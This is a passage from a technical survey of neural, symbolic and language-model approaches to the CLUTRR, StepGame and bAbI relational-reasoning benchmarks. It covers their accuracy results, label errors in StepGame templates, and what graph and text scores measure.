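Many published CLUTRR scores, including the highest, come from systems that receive the family graph behind each story instead of the text. In this graph, every person is a node and every stated relation is a labelled edge. The system must label the missing edge between the two people in the question. The graph network that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2019 worked this way. It lost accuracy on longer chains of relations, and later systems have competed mainly on those.

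The usual training set has 15,000 graphs with chains of two, three or four facts, and the test chains have up to ten. A harder version leaves the four-fact chains out of training. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) label each edge with one of nine gender-neutral relations, such as "child", "sibling" or "inverse child" (parent). The graphs also contain no extra facts, so the chain is the only route between the two people. A system therefore does not have to interpret sentences, ignore distractors or infer anyone's gender.

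### Replacing two relations with one

Suppose a graph has five edges. Nora's sister is Ida, Ida's father is Karl, Karl's father is Paul, Paul's wife is Vera, and Vera's daughter is Mia. The question is what Mia is to Nora. The names don't matter, so the chain is just a row of relations, which a reader can shorten one step at a time:

1. sister, father, father, wife, daughter
2. father, father, wife, daughter (a sister's father is one's own father)
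3. father, mother, daughter (a father's wife is one's mother, since the benchmark ignores stepmothers)
4. father, sister (a mother's daughter is one's sister)
5. aunt (a father's sister is one's aunt)

Each step replaces two neighbouring relations with one, so a chain of k relations takes k − 1 steps. The training set includes all the two-fact combinations, so a system that works this way already has every rule it needs for longer chains. Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, prove that when all the rules have this form, a relation between two people follows from the facts exactly when some path between them can be reduced to that relation, so no other kind of step is needed.

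### Conditional Theorem Provers

Minervini and colleagues' system, the Conditional Theorem Prover (CTP), runs the procedure backwards. It starts from a proposed answer, the goal, and splits it into two subgoals until every subgoal matches an edge of the graph. For the goal "Mia is Nora's aunt", the steps could be:

1. Nora has a father, and Mia is his sister.
2. No edge gives Nora's father, so the prover splits this subgoal. Nora has a sister (Ida), whose father is Karl.
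3. No edge makes Mia Karl's sister, so the prover splits this subgoal too. Karl has a mother, whose daughter is Mia.
4. No edge gives Karl's mother. Karl has a father (Paul), whose wife is Vera, and Vera's daughter is Mia.

After four splits, all five edges support the goal. A wrong goal such as "Mia is Nora's grandmother" should lead to subgoals that match the edges poorly.

CTP has to learn its rules from examples, so it must allow partial matches. It represents each relation as a vector, and the closer two vectors are, the closer their match score is to 1. A proof's score is its lowest match score, and a goal's score is that of its best proof. If the match scores in the example were 0.97, 0.95, 0.9, 0.96 and 0.98, the proof would score 0.9. Training can then adjust the vectors using only the answers.

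Earlier systems of this kind, called Neural Theorem Provers, tried every rule on every goal, and the number of possible proofs quickly became unmanageable. CTP instead generates rules that suit the goal. In its simplest version, it computes the two subgoal relations from the vector θ of the goal's relation, as W₁θ + b₁ and W₂θ + b₂, where the W and b values are learned. After training, the vector for "aunt" might map to vectors near "father" and "sister". For CLUTRR, Minervini and colleagues used five such generators, so the prover could split each goal in up to five ways.

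The rules CTP learned can also be made readable by replacing each generated vector with the nearest named relation. They include that a child's child is a grandchild, a spouse's child is one's own child, and a spouse's parent is an in-law. No one had supplied these rules, so CTP does the rule learning that CLUTRR was built to test.

The simplest version scored 99% on chains of five facts and 95% on chains of ten. On chains of ten, a version that could choose only among existing relations scored 91%, and one that kept its rules in a readable memory scored 90%.

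CTP's design also mirrors CLUTRR's generator, which builds each chain by splitting a target relation in the same way. CTP's high scores show that it recovered the rules, but its design already included the idea that answers come from combining relations two at a time along a path. In *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's benchmarks and several recent model architectures are built on the assumption that reasoning reduces to composing paths, and that such models are hard to extend to other settings.

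### Why the order of the steps matters

In the third row of the example, Nora's chain has shrunk to father, mother, daughter. The next step combined "mother" and "daughter" into "sister", and a father's sister can only be an aunt. Combining "father" and "mother" first gives "grandmother" instead, and a grandmother's daughter can be either one's mother or one's aunt. The row no longer shows that this grandmother is the father's mother, which would rule out Nora's own mother.

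A bad order can also produce a relation that was never in the training data, which the system has no good way to represent. Khalid and Schockaert give the chain father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother. Combining from left to right gives the father's cousin after four relations. Combining everything after the first "father" gives "aunt", and a father's aunt is a great-aunt, so this order never needs to represent the father's cousin. The nephew's sibling in Hugo's story caused the same problem.

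A chain of five relations can be combined in 14 different orders, and a chain of ten in 4,862. Ordinary graph networks effectively use only one, because they pass information outwards from a person one edge at a time. Systems that do well on long chains need some way to try other orders.

### Edge Transformers and Epistemic GNNs

Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, avoid choosing an order by storing a vector for every pair of people instead of every person. To update the vector for Nora and Mia, the network takes each third person, combines the vector for Nora and that person with the vector for that person and Mia, and then takes a weighted average of the results. After enough rounds, the vector for Karl and Mia can encode "sister", and the update for Nora and Mia can use it. Each round can join two chains of relations that earlier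 rounds worked out, so four of the network's eight rounds could in principle cover ten relations.

A chain of ten facts has 11 people, which gives 121 ordered pairs. Each pair has 11 candidates for the third person, so there are 1,331 combinations per round. This count grows with the cube of the number of people, which limits the method to fairly small graphs.

Bergen and colleagues tested whether combining two vectors was responsible for the results. When they computed each contribution from only one of the two, accuracy on ten-fact chains fell from 92.1% to 75.2%. The chain lengths in the training set had a larger effect. When they left out four-fact chains, the intact network scored 58.1% on ten-fact chains, although they had more than doubled the training set to 35,000 graphs.

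Nothing in an Edge Transformer requires the vector for a worked-out relation to resemble the vector for a stated one. If the two drift apart, each further step uses input that differs more from the training data. Khalid and Schockaert rule this out in their network, the Epistemic GNN. It describes the link between two people as a probability distribution over a fixed list of basic relations, and combining two distributions f and r always gives another one:

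φ(f, r) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ rⱼ aᵢⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the learned distribution for relation i followed by relation j. The output is always of the same kind as the input, so the network can use it again at any length. When Khalid and Schockaert removed this constraint, average accuracy on chains of four to ten facts fell from 99% to 36%.

The distributions also help with the order of the steps. The network works forwards from one end of the chain and backwards from the other, then multiplies the two results at the people in between. For the row father, mother, daughter, the forward pass might end with a probability of 0.5 each for "mother" and "aunt", while the backward pass gives "aunt" a probability of 1, so only "aunt" is left. For a ten-fact chain, the two passes cover nine of the 4,862 orders, but that is nearly always enough. With only the forward pass, accuracy on ten facts fell from 99% to 82%.

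The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Khalid and Schockaert collected for models trained on two to four facts. Some come from their own runs and others from earlier papers.

| System | 5 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic GNN | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| CTP, simplest version | 99 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| Edge Transformer | 99 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| LSTM given a list of edges | 98 | 95 | 84 | 78 |
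| Graph attention network | 99 | 85 | 71 | 68 |

The systems in the table score almost the same at five facts, and the gaps between the best ones are still small at ten. The usual test file has 826 graphs with five to ten facts, or about 138 of each size, so a difference of three points at one size is about four graphs.

The LSTM has no graph-specific components and reads the edges as a list of triples, such as "Nora, sister, Ida". In Li and Minervini's experiments, three simple recurrent networks given such lists scored between 87% and 92% on problems with ten facts, while graph networks scored between 32% and 62%. But the recurrent networks were very sensitive to the order of the triples. If the list follows the chain, a network can combine relations as it reads, without searching for the path.

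### The same component with graphs and with text

Mohsenvand's 2026 paper, *Attention at Absolute Zero*, gives the most direct comparison between graph and text input. Like the Edge Transformer, its added component keeps a state for every pair of people and updates it through a third person. The component only checks whether any third person supports a relation and stores the answer as a bit, whereas ordinary attention takes a weighted average of all the candidates, which blurs as their number grows. For CLUTRR there are twenty relations, this time with gender, so each pair has twenty bits. A learned table records which two relations give which third one, out of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible rules.

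Given the family graphs, the component correctly answered all 826 test stories with five to ten relations. On the whole test file, including shorter stories, it answered 1,039 of 1,048 correctly and missed only the nine ambiguous short ones. In all six training runs, it learned exactly the 62 rules the benchmark uses. It did about as well when trained on stories with two and three relations instead of two to four, answering 1,139 of the 1,146 stories in that version's test file correctly.

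Mohsenvand chose this training method after scoring four earlier ones on the test stories, since the validation stories were too short to reveal the problem. The first method switched on all 8,000 rules and scored 6.7%. Another learned the 62 correct rules plus 89 to 111 wrong ones and scored 47% to 63%. A wrong rule can do little harm in a short story, but in a long one other rules use its false conclusions.

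Choosing a method by its test scores usually makes the final score too optimistic. Here the learned table can be checked separately, and a component with exactly the right 62 rules will handle long chains in any test file. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the final component works, but weaker evidence that a researcher without long stories to check against would have found a successful training method.

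For the text version, Mohsenvand used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. For each two people whose names appear near each other, the model completes a sentence of the form "B is A's …" with one of the twenty relations or "unknown". These readings replace the edges of the graph. The results on the 1,048 stories were as follows:

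| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, reasoning step by step | 33.3% |
| Component using the model's readings as bits | 34.6% |
| Component using the model's confidence in each reading | 56.5% |
| The same, with a trained layer for the readings | 64.6% |
| Component given the graphs | 99.1% |

The model read 88.6% of the stated relations correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read every relation correctly in 55% of five-fact stories and 30% of ten-fact stories. It also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story does not link. When relations are stored as bits, a false relation counts as much as a true one and spreads to other pairs.

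Using the model's confidence reduces this damage. Each reading gets a penalty of −log p, where p is the model's probability for it, and the answer comes from the derivation with the lowest total penalty. A derivation from two readings at p = 0.9 has a penalty of 0.21, while one that needs a reading at p = 0.4 has a penalty of at least 0.92, so the first is chosen. On stories with ten relations, this raised accuracy from 19% to 51%.

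Mohsenvand got the last gain, to 64.6%, by adding a small layer of 75,285 weights between the language model and the component and training it only on the answers. The layer learned to use some relation names for relations they don't describe, in ways that still combined into the right answers, which is a shortcut in the sense used for bAbI. It named only 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, fewer than the model had on its own, so the gain did not come from better reading. The result is still higher than the scores Mohsenvand cites for GPT-4o without hand-written rules, but lower than GPT-5's 73.2%.

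The same design therefore scores about 34 points lower when it has to work from text. Mohsenvand attributes the errors to how the model reads the stories. The rule tables learned from those readings were also worse, again because of misread stories. They held 74 to 81 rules and included all 62 correct ones in only three of six runs.

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar evidence with a stronger model reading the stories. GPT-4o extracted the relations from the same 1,048 stories, and a logic solver combined them. In 697 stories, the extracted relations formed a single path between the two people, so the solver had no conflicting paths to choose from. Even so, only 68.9% of the answers for these stories were right.

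### What a graph score supports

A high graph score on long chains is good evidence that a system has learned how kinship relations combine and can keep applying the rules to chains longer than those in its training set. These are the first two of the four claims in the opening section. The score doesn't measure how well the system handles varied wording, because the system receives no text. Minervini and colleagues list stories in free text as an open problem for CTP.

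A method that combines relations well on CLUTRR may do worse under other rules. GraphLog is a benchmark of artificial worlds, each with its own rules for combining relations. On its five hard worlds, Khalid and Schockaert report 51% to 58% for CTP and 61% to 91% for their own network, although the test graphs are no larger than the training graphs. They also built problems that require combining partial information from several paths, and methods that rely on a single path largely failed on them.

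A table that lists graph and text scores together can easily mislead. An LSTM given a list of edges scored 78% on ten facts, while the better of Sinha and colleagues' two LSTMs scored 58% on two and three facts when reading the stories. A reader who saw both figures under the name "LSTM" might conclude that longer chains are easier. To avoid this confusion, Li and Minervini prefix the names of their recurrent networks with "graph_".

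Scores for the same kind of input can also differ between papers. On problems with ten facts, a plain recurrent network given edge lists and trained on the same lengths scored 64% in the figures Khalid and Schockaert collected and 91% in Li and Minervini's. The choice of settings probably explains part of such gaps. Minervini and colleagues tuned their baselines once on three-edge graphs and once on nine-edge graphs, and tuning on nine-edge graphs uses information about long chains that the training set is meant to exclude.

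## A logic solver applied to all three, and the wrong labels it exposed

The best CLUTRR graph systems learned the rules of kinship from examples and were given facts that had already been extracted. In 2023, Yang and colleagues instead used GPT-3 to extract the facts from each story and combined them with rules written by people. They ran this system on bAbI, StepGame and CLUTRR without training it on any of them.

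### Turning sentences into facts

For StepGame, GPT-3 received a prompt with 13 example sentences and their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. It should translate "D is to the upper right of P", and any other wording with that meaning, as the fact top_right(D, P). GPT-3 did not learn from the examples alone that positions on a clock face stand for directions, so Yang and colleagues listed the direction for each hour in the prompt.

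They sent GPT-3 one sentence at a time. When they tried a whole StepGame story, which has about 20 sentences at k = 10, GPT-3 always left out some facts or got some wrong. CLUTRR and two of the bAbI tasks needed whole stories, because a sentence such as "His name is Henry" means little without the one before it.

Contamination is also less of a concern because GPT-3 read one sentence at a time. It could have memorised a StepGame test item with its answer, but in this setup it never saw the story and the question together.

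### The rules StepGame needs

Yang and colleagues wrote the rules in answer set programming, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them. Their StepGame program has a table that gives each direction a step on the grid, such as (−1, 0) for "left", and in essence four rules:

1. location(B, 0, 0) ← query(A, B)
2. is(B, S, A) ← is(A, R, B), if S is the opposite of R
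3. location(A, x + dx, y + dy) ← location(B, x, y) and is(A, R, B), if R has the step (dx, dy)
4. answer(R) ← query(A, B) and location(A, x, y), if the step of R has the same signs as (x, y)

The first rule puts the second letter in the question at the origin. The next two reverse a relation where necessary and move from one letter to the next. The last rule turns the final position into a direction.

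In the earlier story, D is to the upper right of P, W is on the left side of D, and H is directly below P. The question is where W is relative to H. Rule 1 puts H at (0, 0). Rule 2 turns "H is below P" into "P is above H", so rule 3 puts P at (0, 1), then D at (1, 2) and W at (0, 2). W's x-coordinate is zero and its y-coordinate is positive, so the answer is "above".

The order of the sentences doesn't matter, because the solver applies every rule wherever it fits. Distractors don't change the answer either. K and B never get a position because no fact links them to H, and a second route from P to D gives the same position as the first. A longer chain only makes the solver use rule 3 more often.

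bAbI and CLUTRR need different rules. For thirteen bAbI tasks, the solver uses general axioms about events, under which a state lasts until something ends it, so milk dropped in the garden stays there. For path finding, it looks for the shortest series of moves that reaches the goal, the kind of search that Weston and colleagues had found missing from Memory Networks. CLUTRR needs a few dozen rules about family relationships.

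### Results on bAbI

Yang and colleagues compared the system with GPT-3 on its own, once with a few solved examples in the prompt and once with chain-of-thought. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-3, examples only | GPT-3, chain-of-thought | GPT-3 and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Two supporting facts | 60.8 | 72.2 | 100 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 39.6 | 54.1 | 100 |
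| 5. Three-argument relations | 88.2 | 89.1 | 99.8 |
| 15. Basic deduction | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 17. Positional reasoning | 66.0 | 70.8 | 100 |
| 19. Path finding | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |
| Mean of all twenty tasks | 80.34 | 86.18 | 99.99 |

With chain-of-thought, GPT-3 reached Weston and colleagues' 95% pass mark on ten of the twenty bAbI tasks. Writing out the steps helped it nearly solve basic deduction but hardly helped with path finding.

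The solver's answers differed from the labels on two of the 20,000 questions, both in task 5. In one story, Bill passes Mary the football and later gives her the apple, and the question is what Bill gave to Mary. The label is "football", but the solver answered "apple" because its rules select the latest handover. Yang and colleagues call both questions ambiguous. These are probably the two that Lee and colleagues reported in 2015.

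The system was also the cheapest of the three, at $41 in GPT-3 fees, compared with $190 and $280 for the two kinds of prompt. The same sentences recur in many bAbI stories, and GPT-3 had to translate each one only once.

### Results on StepGame

Yang and colleagues used the noise set of StepGame. The table also includes results from *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming* for two trained systems, TP-MANN and SynSup. SynSup is a language model that Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2022) trained first on another synthetic spatial dataset and then on StepGame. Accuracies are in per cent.

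| System | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-MANN | 85.8 | 60.3 | 50.2 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| SynSup | 98.6 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 52.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-3, examples only | 55 | 37 | 25 | 30 | 32 | 22 | 31 |
| GPT-3, chain-of-thought | 61 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-3 (Curie) and solver | 44.7 | 38.8 | 40.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
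| GPT-3 (Davinci) and solver | 92.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 88.3 |

Curie is a smaller version of GPT-3. To save money, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3 alone on 100 items for each k and the solver system on 1,000. As k increased, the accuracy of GPT-3 alone with chain-of-thought fell from 61% to 25%, while Davinci with the solver stayed between 88% and 94%.

Apart from the difference in rules, GPT-3 on its own had to read the whole story at once, while the solver system split it into sentences. Yang and colleagues had found that GPT-3 misreads long stories even when it only has to list the facts, so part of the solver system's lead may come from the splitting. Giving GPT-3 the extracted facts and letting it reason from those would separate this effect from that of the rules.

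Curie misreads many sentences, which should lower its score more on longer chains, yet it did better at k = 5 than at k = 1. The scoring may explain this. The published rules derive several positions for one letter when the facts contradict each other, and so give several answers. If Yang and colleagues accepted any set of answers that included the label, misread sentences would lower the score less in longer stories. Their result on bAbI's induction task also suggests this kind of scoring. Their rule gives an animal every colour found in its species, so it would derive two answers for a story with green and yellow lions, but they report 100% on that task.

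### Fourteen faulty templates

Because the system's facts and rules can be inspected, Yang and colleagues could trace each disagreement with a label to its source. They checked the first 100 items for each k by hand. Davinci with the solver disagreed with the label on 108 of these 1,000 items, and the label was wrong in 107 of them. In the remaining case, GPT-3 misread a position between 2 and 3 on a clock face as "right" instead of "upper-right".

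In one faulty item, J and Y are on a horizontal line with J to the right of Y, and the question is where Y is relative to J. The label is "right", but the correct answer is "left". The generator takes the label from the relation it picked, not from the sentence it printed.

Li and colleagues examined 214 templates in 2024 and found 14 such faults. Only the templates for "above" and "left" have none. Four faulty templates for "right" reverse the two letters, like the one about J and Y. One sentence, which places a letter above and to the right of another at about 45 degrees, is used for three different directions. Two templates leave out the second letter. Li and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers' answers were poorly checked, but the repeated sentence suggests that some faults arose later, when Shi and colleagues adapted the templates for one direction to the others.

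Many more test items contain a faulty sentence than have a wrong label (10.7%). On the noise set, 20.43% of items contain a faulty sentence at k = 1 and 74.21% at k = 10. A faulty sentence often has no effect on the answer, so the label can still be correct.

Suppose the generator puts P above H, D above P, and W to the lower left of D. For the last relation it uses a faulty template, which says that W is at the 10 position of a clock face around D. That means upper left. The effect depends on which letters the question is about:

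- If the question is where P is relative to H, the answer is "above" whatever the last sentence says, because W is not on the route.
- If the question is where W is relative to H, the intended position is (0, 1) + (0, 1) + (−1, −1) = (−1, 1), and the position in the text is (−1, 3). Both are to the upper left, so the label is still right.
- If the question is where W is relative to P, the intended position is (−1, 0) and the position in the text is (−1, 2). The label is "left", but the correct answer is "upper-left".

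The generator could build a question from any of six pairs of letters in this story, and only two of them, W with P and W with D, would get a wrong label.

The same reasoning explains the totals. If we assume that each sentence has a 7.64% chance of being faulty, the rate for one-sentence stories in the clean set, and that the question is about two random letters, we can estimate how often a fault lies on the route between them. All figures in the table are percentages.

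| Items | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set, faulty sentence anywhere | 7.64 | 15.03 | 20.87 | 32.54 | 54.29 |
| Noise set, faulty sentence anywhere | 20.43 | 30.19 | 34.59 | 57.13 | 74.21 |
| Faulty sentence on the route (estimate) | 7.6 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Davinci and solver disagree with the label | 7.4 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 11.7 |

For one and two links, the solver's disagreements match the estimate almost exactly. At k = 10, about a quarter of the questions have a fault on the route, but fewer than half of those faults seem to change the answer. If Yang and colleagues accepted several answers, that would also lower the last row.

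### How a trained model outscored correct reasoning

SynSup scored higher than the solver system for k = 1, 2 and 3. Yang and colleagues call this lead misleading, because SynSup's training items contain the same faulty templates as the test items. A trained model can learn that the sentence about J and Y goes with the label "right", just as it learns any other wording.

At k = 1, a system that reads every sentence correctly is marked wrong on all 14 faulty templates. These make up about 7% of items, so the system can score only about 93%. The solver system scored 92.6%.

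A model that has memorised the label for each template loses points only where one sentence goes with several labels. The 45-degree sentence has three labels, so the model is wrong for at least two of the three directions. The sentence about the 10 position has two, so the model is wrong for one. Each of these three cases accounts for 1/8 × 1/26 of the items, or about 0.5%. Together they lower the best possible score by 1.4 points to 98.6%, which is exactly what SynSup scored. The match to the decimal is partly luck, but a system that gives the correct answers without having learned the faults cannot score above 93%.

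This affects every comparison on the original StepGame between a model trained on it and a language model that is only prompted. The trained model has an advantage of up to about six points at k = 1. From k = 4 on, SynSup does badly enough on long chains that the solver system leads despite this advantage, by 15 points at k = 4 and 43 at k = 10.

### The corrected dataset

Some faulty items cannot be repaired, because when a sentence leaves out a letter, nobody can tell where that letter should be. According to *SpatialLM-StepGame* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024), which describes the corrected dataset, a script therefore removed every item with a faulty sentence. Each corrected test file still has 10,000 items, so new items presumably replaced the removed ones.

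Removing items probably also lowers the average number of distractors in the noise set, because a story with many distractors is more likely to contain a faulty sentence than a short one. At k = 10, only about a quarter of the original noisy stories qualify for the corrected set. A small rise in a system's score between the two versions may therefore be due to shorter stories as well as correct labels.

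On the corrected data, Davinci with the solver made two errors in 1,000 items, both in reading, while Curie with the solver scored between 42% and 67%. Li and colleagues had also tested the models on translating one sentence for each of 200 templates. Curie got 119 wrong and Davinci got two wrong.

Li and colleagues then replaced GPT-3 with a program that compares each sentence with the list of templates and looks up the relation. Combined with the same rules as before, the program scored 100% at every k. They acknowledge that it needs the list in advance and would fail on new wording until someone added it to the list.

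### CLUTRR 1.0 and 1.3

Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-3 alone on CLUTRR, so the comparison is with trained networks. One of them, GSM, combines a neural network with symbolic rules. CLUTRR 1.0 is the original release. Yang and colleagues also made 400 new items with version 1.3 of the generator, which corrects some errors in the original. Each story has a chain of three facts, and three quarters also have one distractor. Accuracies are in per cent.

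| Stories | LSTM with attention (version 1.0) | GSM (version 1.0) | GPT-3 and solver (version 1.0) | GPT-3 and solver (version 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 97.0 |
| Supporting noise | 67 | 48.6 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Irrelevant noise | 51 | 62.9 | 74.8 | 92.0 |
| Disconnected noise | 57 | 52.8 | 67.4 | 90.0 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores on version 1.0 to errors in the paraphrases and to family graphs that violate common sense. The jump from 68.5% to 97.0% on clean stories supports their explanation, but the two versions contain different stories. Yang and colleagues also do not report how many labels are wrong in version 1.0, as they do for StepGame.

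Some of the disagreements on version 1.0 may come from different conventions. The solver's rules allow for brothers-in-law and the generator's don't, so in the story of Charles and Randolph the solver would leave both "brother" and "brother-in-law" open, while the label is "brother".

The test files of version 1.0 also differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of stories with supporting facts, one released with clean training data and the other with noisy training data. It scored 62% on the first and 83% on the second. It doesn't train on either, so the gap must come from the test stories. When networks trained on different files score differently, some of the difference may therefore also come from the test stories rather than from what the networks learned.

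On version 1.3, the system got 363 of the 400 items right. Yang and colleagues blame the data for 16 of the 37 errors and GPT-3 for the other 21. Nine of the 16 have a distractor with the wrong person's name in it, and five come from impossible families, such as one in which a girl's aunt is married to her father. Six of GPT-3's 21 errors, the largest group, involve people without names. For example, given a sentence in which Watt and Celestine ask their mother for permission to swim, GPT-3 returned the fact that Celestine is Watt's mother. Another kind of error was returning "mom", a word that the solver's rules do not contain.

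Simpler wording removed nearly all of these errors. On CLUTRR-S, a version of the benchmark with short sentences such as "Jon is Carol's brother", the system got 562 of 563 items right.

### What a short program leaves to measure

The rules for StepGame fit on half a page, and with correct facts they give the right answer for any number of links and distractors. A long StepGame item is therefore hard because a system has to read simple sentences correctly and then carry out a short procedure without error, not because it poses a deep spatial problem. GPT-3 was far better at reading the sentences than at carrying out the procedure.

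StepGame can still test whether a neural network has learned spatial reasoning, even though a special-purpose program solved all the corrected items. GPT-4 made errors on those items even when Li and colleagues prompted it to track coordinates step by step. They conclude from the program's perfect score that the field needs harder versions of StepGame with more natural text, since such programs can easily handle sentences generated from templates.

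A defender of the benchmarks could object that the program was given the rules. Weston and colleagues had warned against such solutions for bAbI. The objection is strongest for CLUTRR, which Sinha and colleagues built to test whether a system can work out the rules of kinship from examples. The solver system's 97% does not measure that ability. The objection is weaker for StepGame, since few people hoped a network would discover how to add up steps on a grid.

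Later work also tried having a language model write the rules. In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to write the whole StepGame program for each item. Their prompt included two solved examples with all the rules, so the model mainly had to copy the rules and translate the sentences. When it wrote one program per item, it scored 45% on stories with one link. They then drew several programs for each item, discarded those with syntax errors and kept the ones that passed thresholds for quality and variety. With this method, the model scored 80% on stories with one link, 65% with five and 0.5% with fifteen.

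The rules are the same at every length, so the collapse must come from the step where the model writes the program. If errors had kept building up at the rate seen between one and five links, the score at fifteen would have been about 39%. The model had seen examples with at most four links, and it tended to repeat lines until it ran out of space, which may explain the rest of the drop. After training on about a third of the 341,284 training items, which had up to 24 links, the same model scored 100%.

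Ishay and Lee, two of the three developers of the 2023 system, removed the hand-written rules entirely in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026). They note that the earlier system needed new rules and examples for each kind of problem and could not recover from a faulty translation. In the new system, a language model writes the program, runs it, reads the solver's output and revises the program until the model accepts the result. Across six benchmarks, including logic puzzles and unusual Sudokus, this raised the average accuracy of five models from 51.3% to 78.0%.

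None of the six is bAbI, StepGame or CLUTRR. On CLUTRR, such a system would not need anyone to write down that a sister's daughter is a niece, but it would get that rule from its general training text rather than from the benchmark's examples. Borroto and colleagues' system finds rules that explain the training answers, which is closer to what Sinha and colleagues had in mind, but it failed on three bAbI tasks that need only a few rules.

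## Language models on StepGame and CLUTRR, 2023 to 2026

In the solver systems, the language model only reads the story. A language model tested on its own must also work out the answer, so its score measures both skills. In 2023, GPT-3 scored only 25% on StepGame at k = 10, even with chain-of-thought prompting. Li and colleagues then tested how much of this failure better prompting could remove, using their corrected items and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

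### GPT-4 with three kinds of prompt

Li and colleagues used clean stories and put five solved examples with the same k in each prompt. The prompt also listed the nine possible answers and explained the conventions, for example that both 1 and 2 on a clock face mean upper-right.

In the plainest version the examples showed only the labels, so GPT-4 answered immediately. In the chain-of-thought version, each written step had three parts. GPT-4 had to find an unused sentence about the current letter, restate it as a simple relation, and add the matching step on the grid. For the story of H, P, D and W, with the question where W is relative to H, a solution would run like this:

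1. W is at (0, 0). Sentence 2 puts W to the left of D, so D is at (1, 0).
2. Sentence 1 puts D to the upper right of P, so P is at (0, −1).
3. Sentence 3 puts H directly below P, so H is at (0, −2). W is therefore above H.

The last version added a search for the right chain of sentences before any calculation. GPT-4 listed the linked pairs of letters, proposed ways to extend the chain, and rated whether each partial chain could reach the target as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The search kept the three best partial chains at every step. For example, to find where D is relative to H, GPT-4 might step from D to W, which is a dead end, but the search would still have the chain from D to P.

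These are GPT-4's accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 100 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Chain-of-thought | – | 80 | 75 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| Search, then chain-of-thought | – | – | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Each cell is based on 20 items, so one item changes the score by five points. A score of 65% has a standard error of 10.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. The interval for the 95% score in the last row is about 76% to 99%. These intervals overlap, so the comparison at k = 10 alone is weak evidence that the search helps.

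Pooling the eight columns from k = 3 to k = 10 gives 160 items per row and averages of 37.5%, 79.4% and 90.0%, with standard errors between two and four points. Written steps clearly helped a lot, and the search probably added about ten points. The table can't show whether accuracy with chain-of-thought really drops after k = 8.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of sample size with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model. With 1,000 items per k, its accuracy fell steadily as k grew, but with 100 or 30 it sometimes rose from one k to the next.

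Li and colleagues also gave the chains that GPT-4 had found to two older models, GPT-3 (Davinci) and Turbo, and had them do the remaining steps. From k = 3 to k = 10, Davinci averaged 53% and Turbo 34%. In a separate test, Turbo had misread only 8 of 200 single sentences. It therefore got about two thirds of the questions wrong even though it had the right sentences in the right order and could read nearly all of them. Finding the chain was the main difficulty for GPT-4, as Li and colleagues argue, but Turbo also either failed at reversing relations and adding steps or lost track of information in the long prompt.

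### The same stories as text, lists and grids

*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* gives the fullest recent results by k. It tests GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 125 items per k, and two open-weight models, Meta's LLaMA3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 500.

Each model received the stories as the original text, a list of relations, a grid and a pruned grid. A model made the list by extracting facts such as "W, left, D" from the sentences, and a Python program then placed the letters on the grid according to those facts. The story of H, P, D and W becomes three rows, with W and D in the top row, P below W, and H below P. The pruned grid keeps only the letters that the model selects as relevant to the question. Accuracies are in per cent, and the mean covers all ten values of k.

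| Model | Input | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-70B | Text | 93 | 62 | 50 | 36 | 32 | 27 | 44.7 |
| | List of relations | 88 | 65 | 48 | 35 | 31 | 26 | 42.1 |
| | Pruned grid | 92 | 92 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 82 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Text | 94 | 78 | 72 | 65 | 63 | 50 | 67.0 |
| | List of relations | 89 | 77 | 69 | 58 | 56 | 45 | 60.6 |
| | Pruned grid | 92 | 90 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 78 | 84.1 |
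| GPT-5.1 | Text | 99 | 92 | 85 | 79 | 62 | 58 | 74.3 |
| | List of relations | 100 | 93 | 77 | 57 | 61 | 39 | 64.5 |
| | Pruned grid | 92 | 92 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 88.1 |

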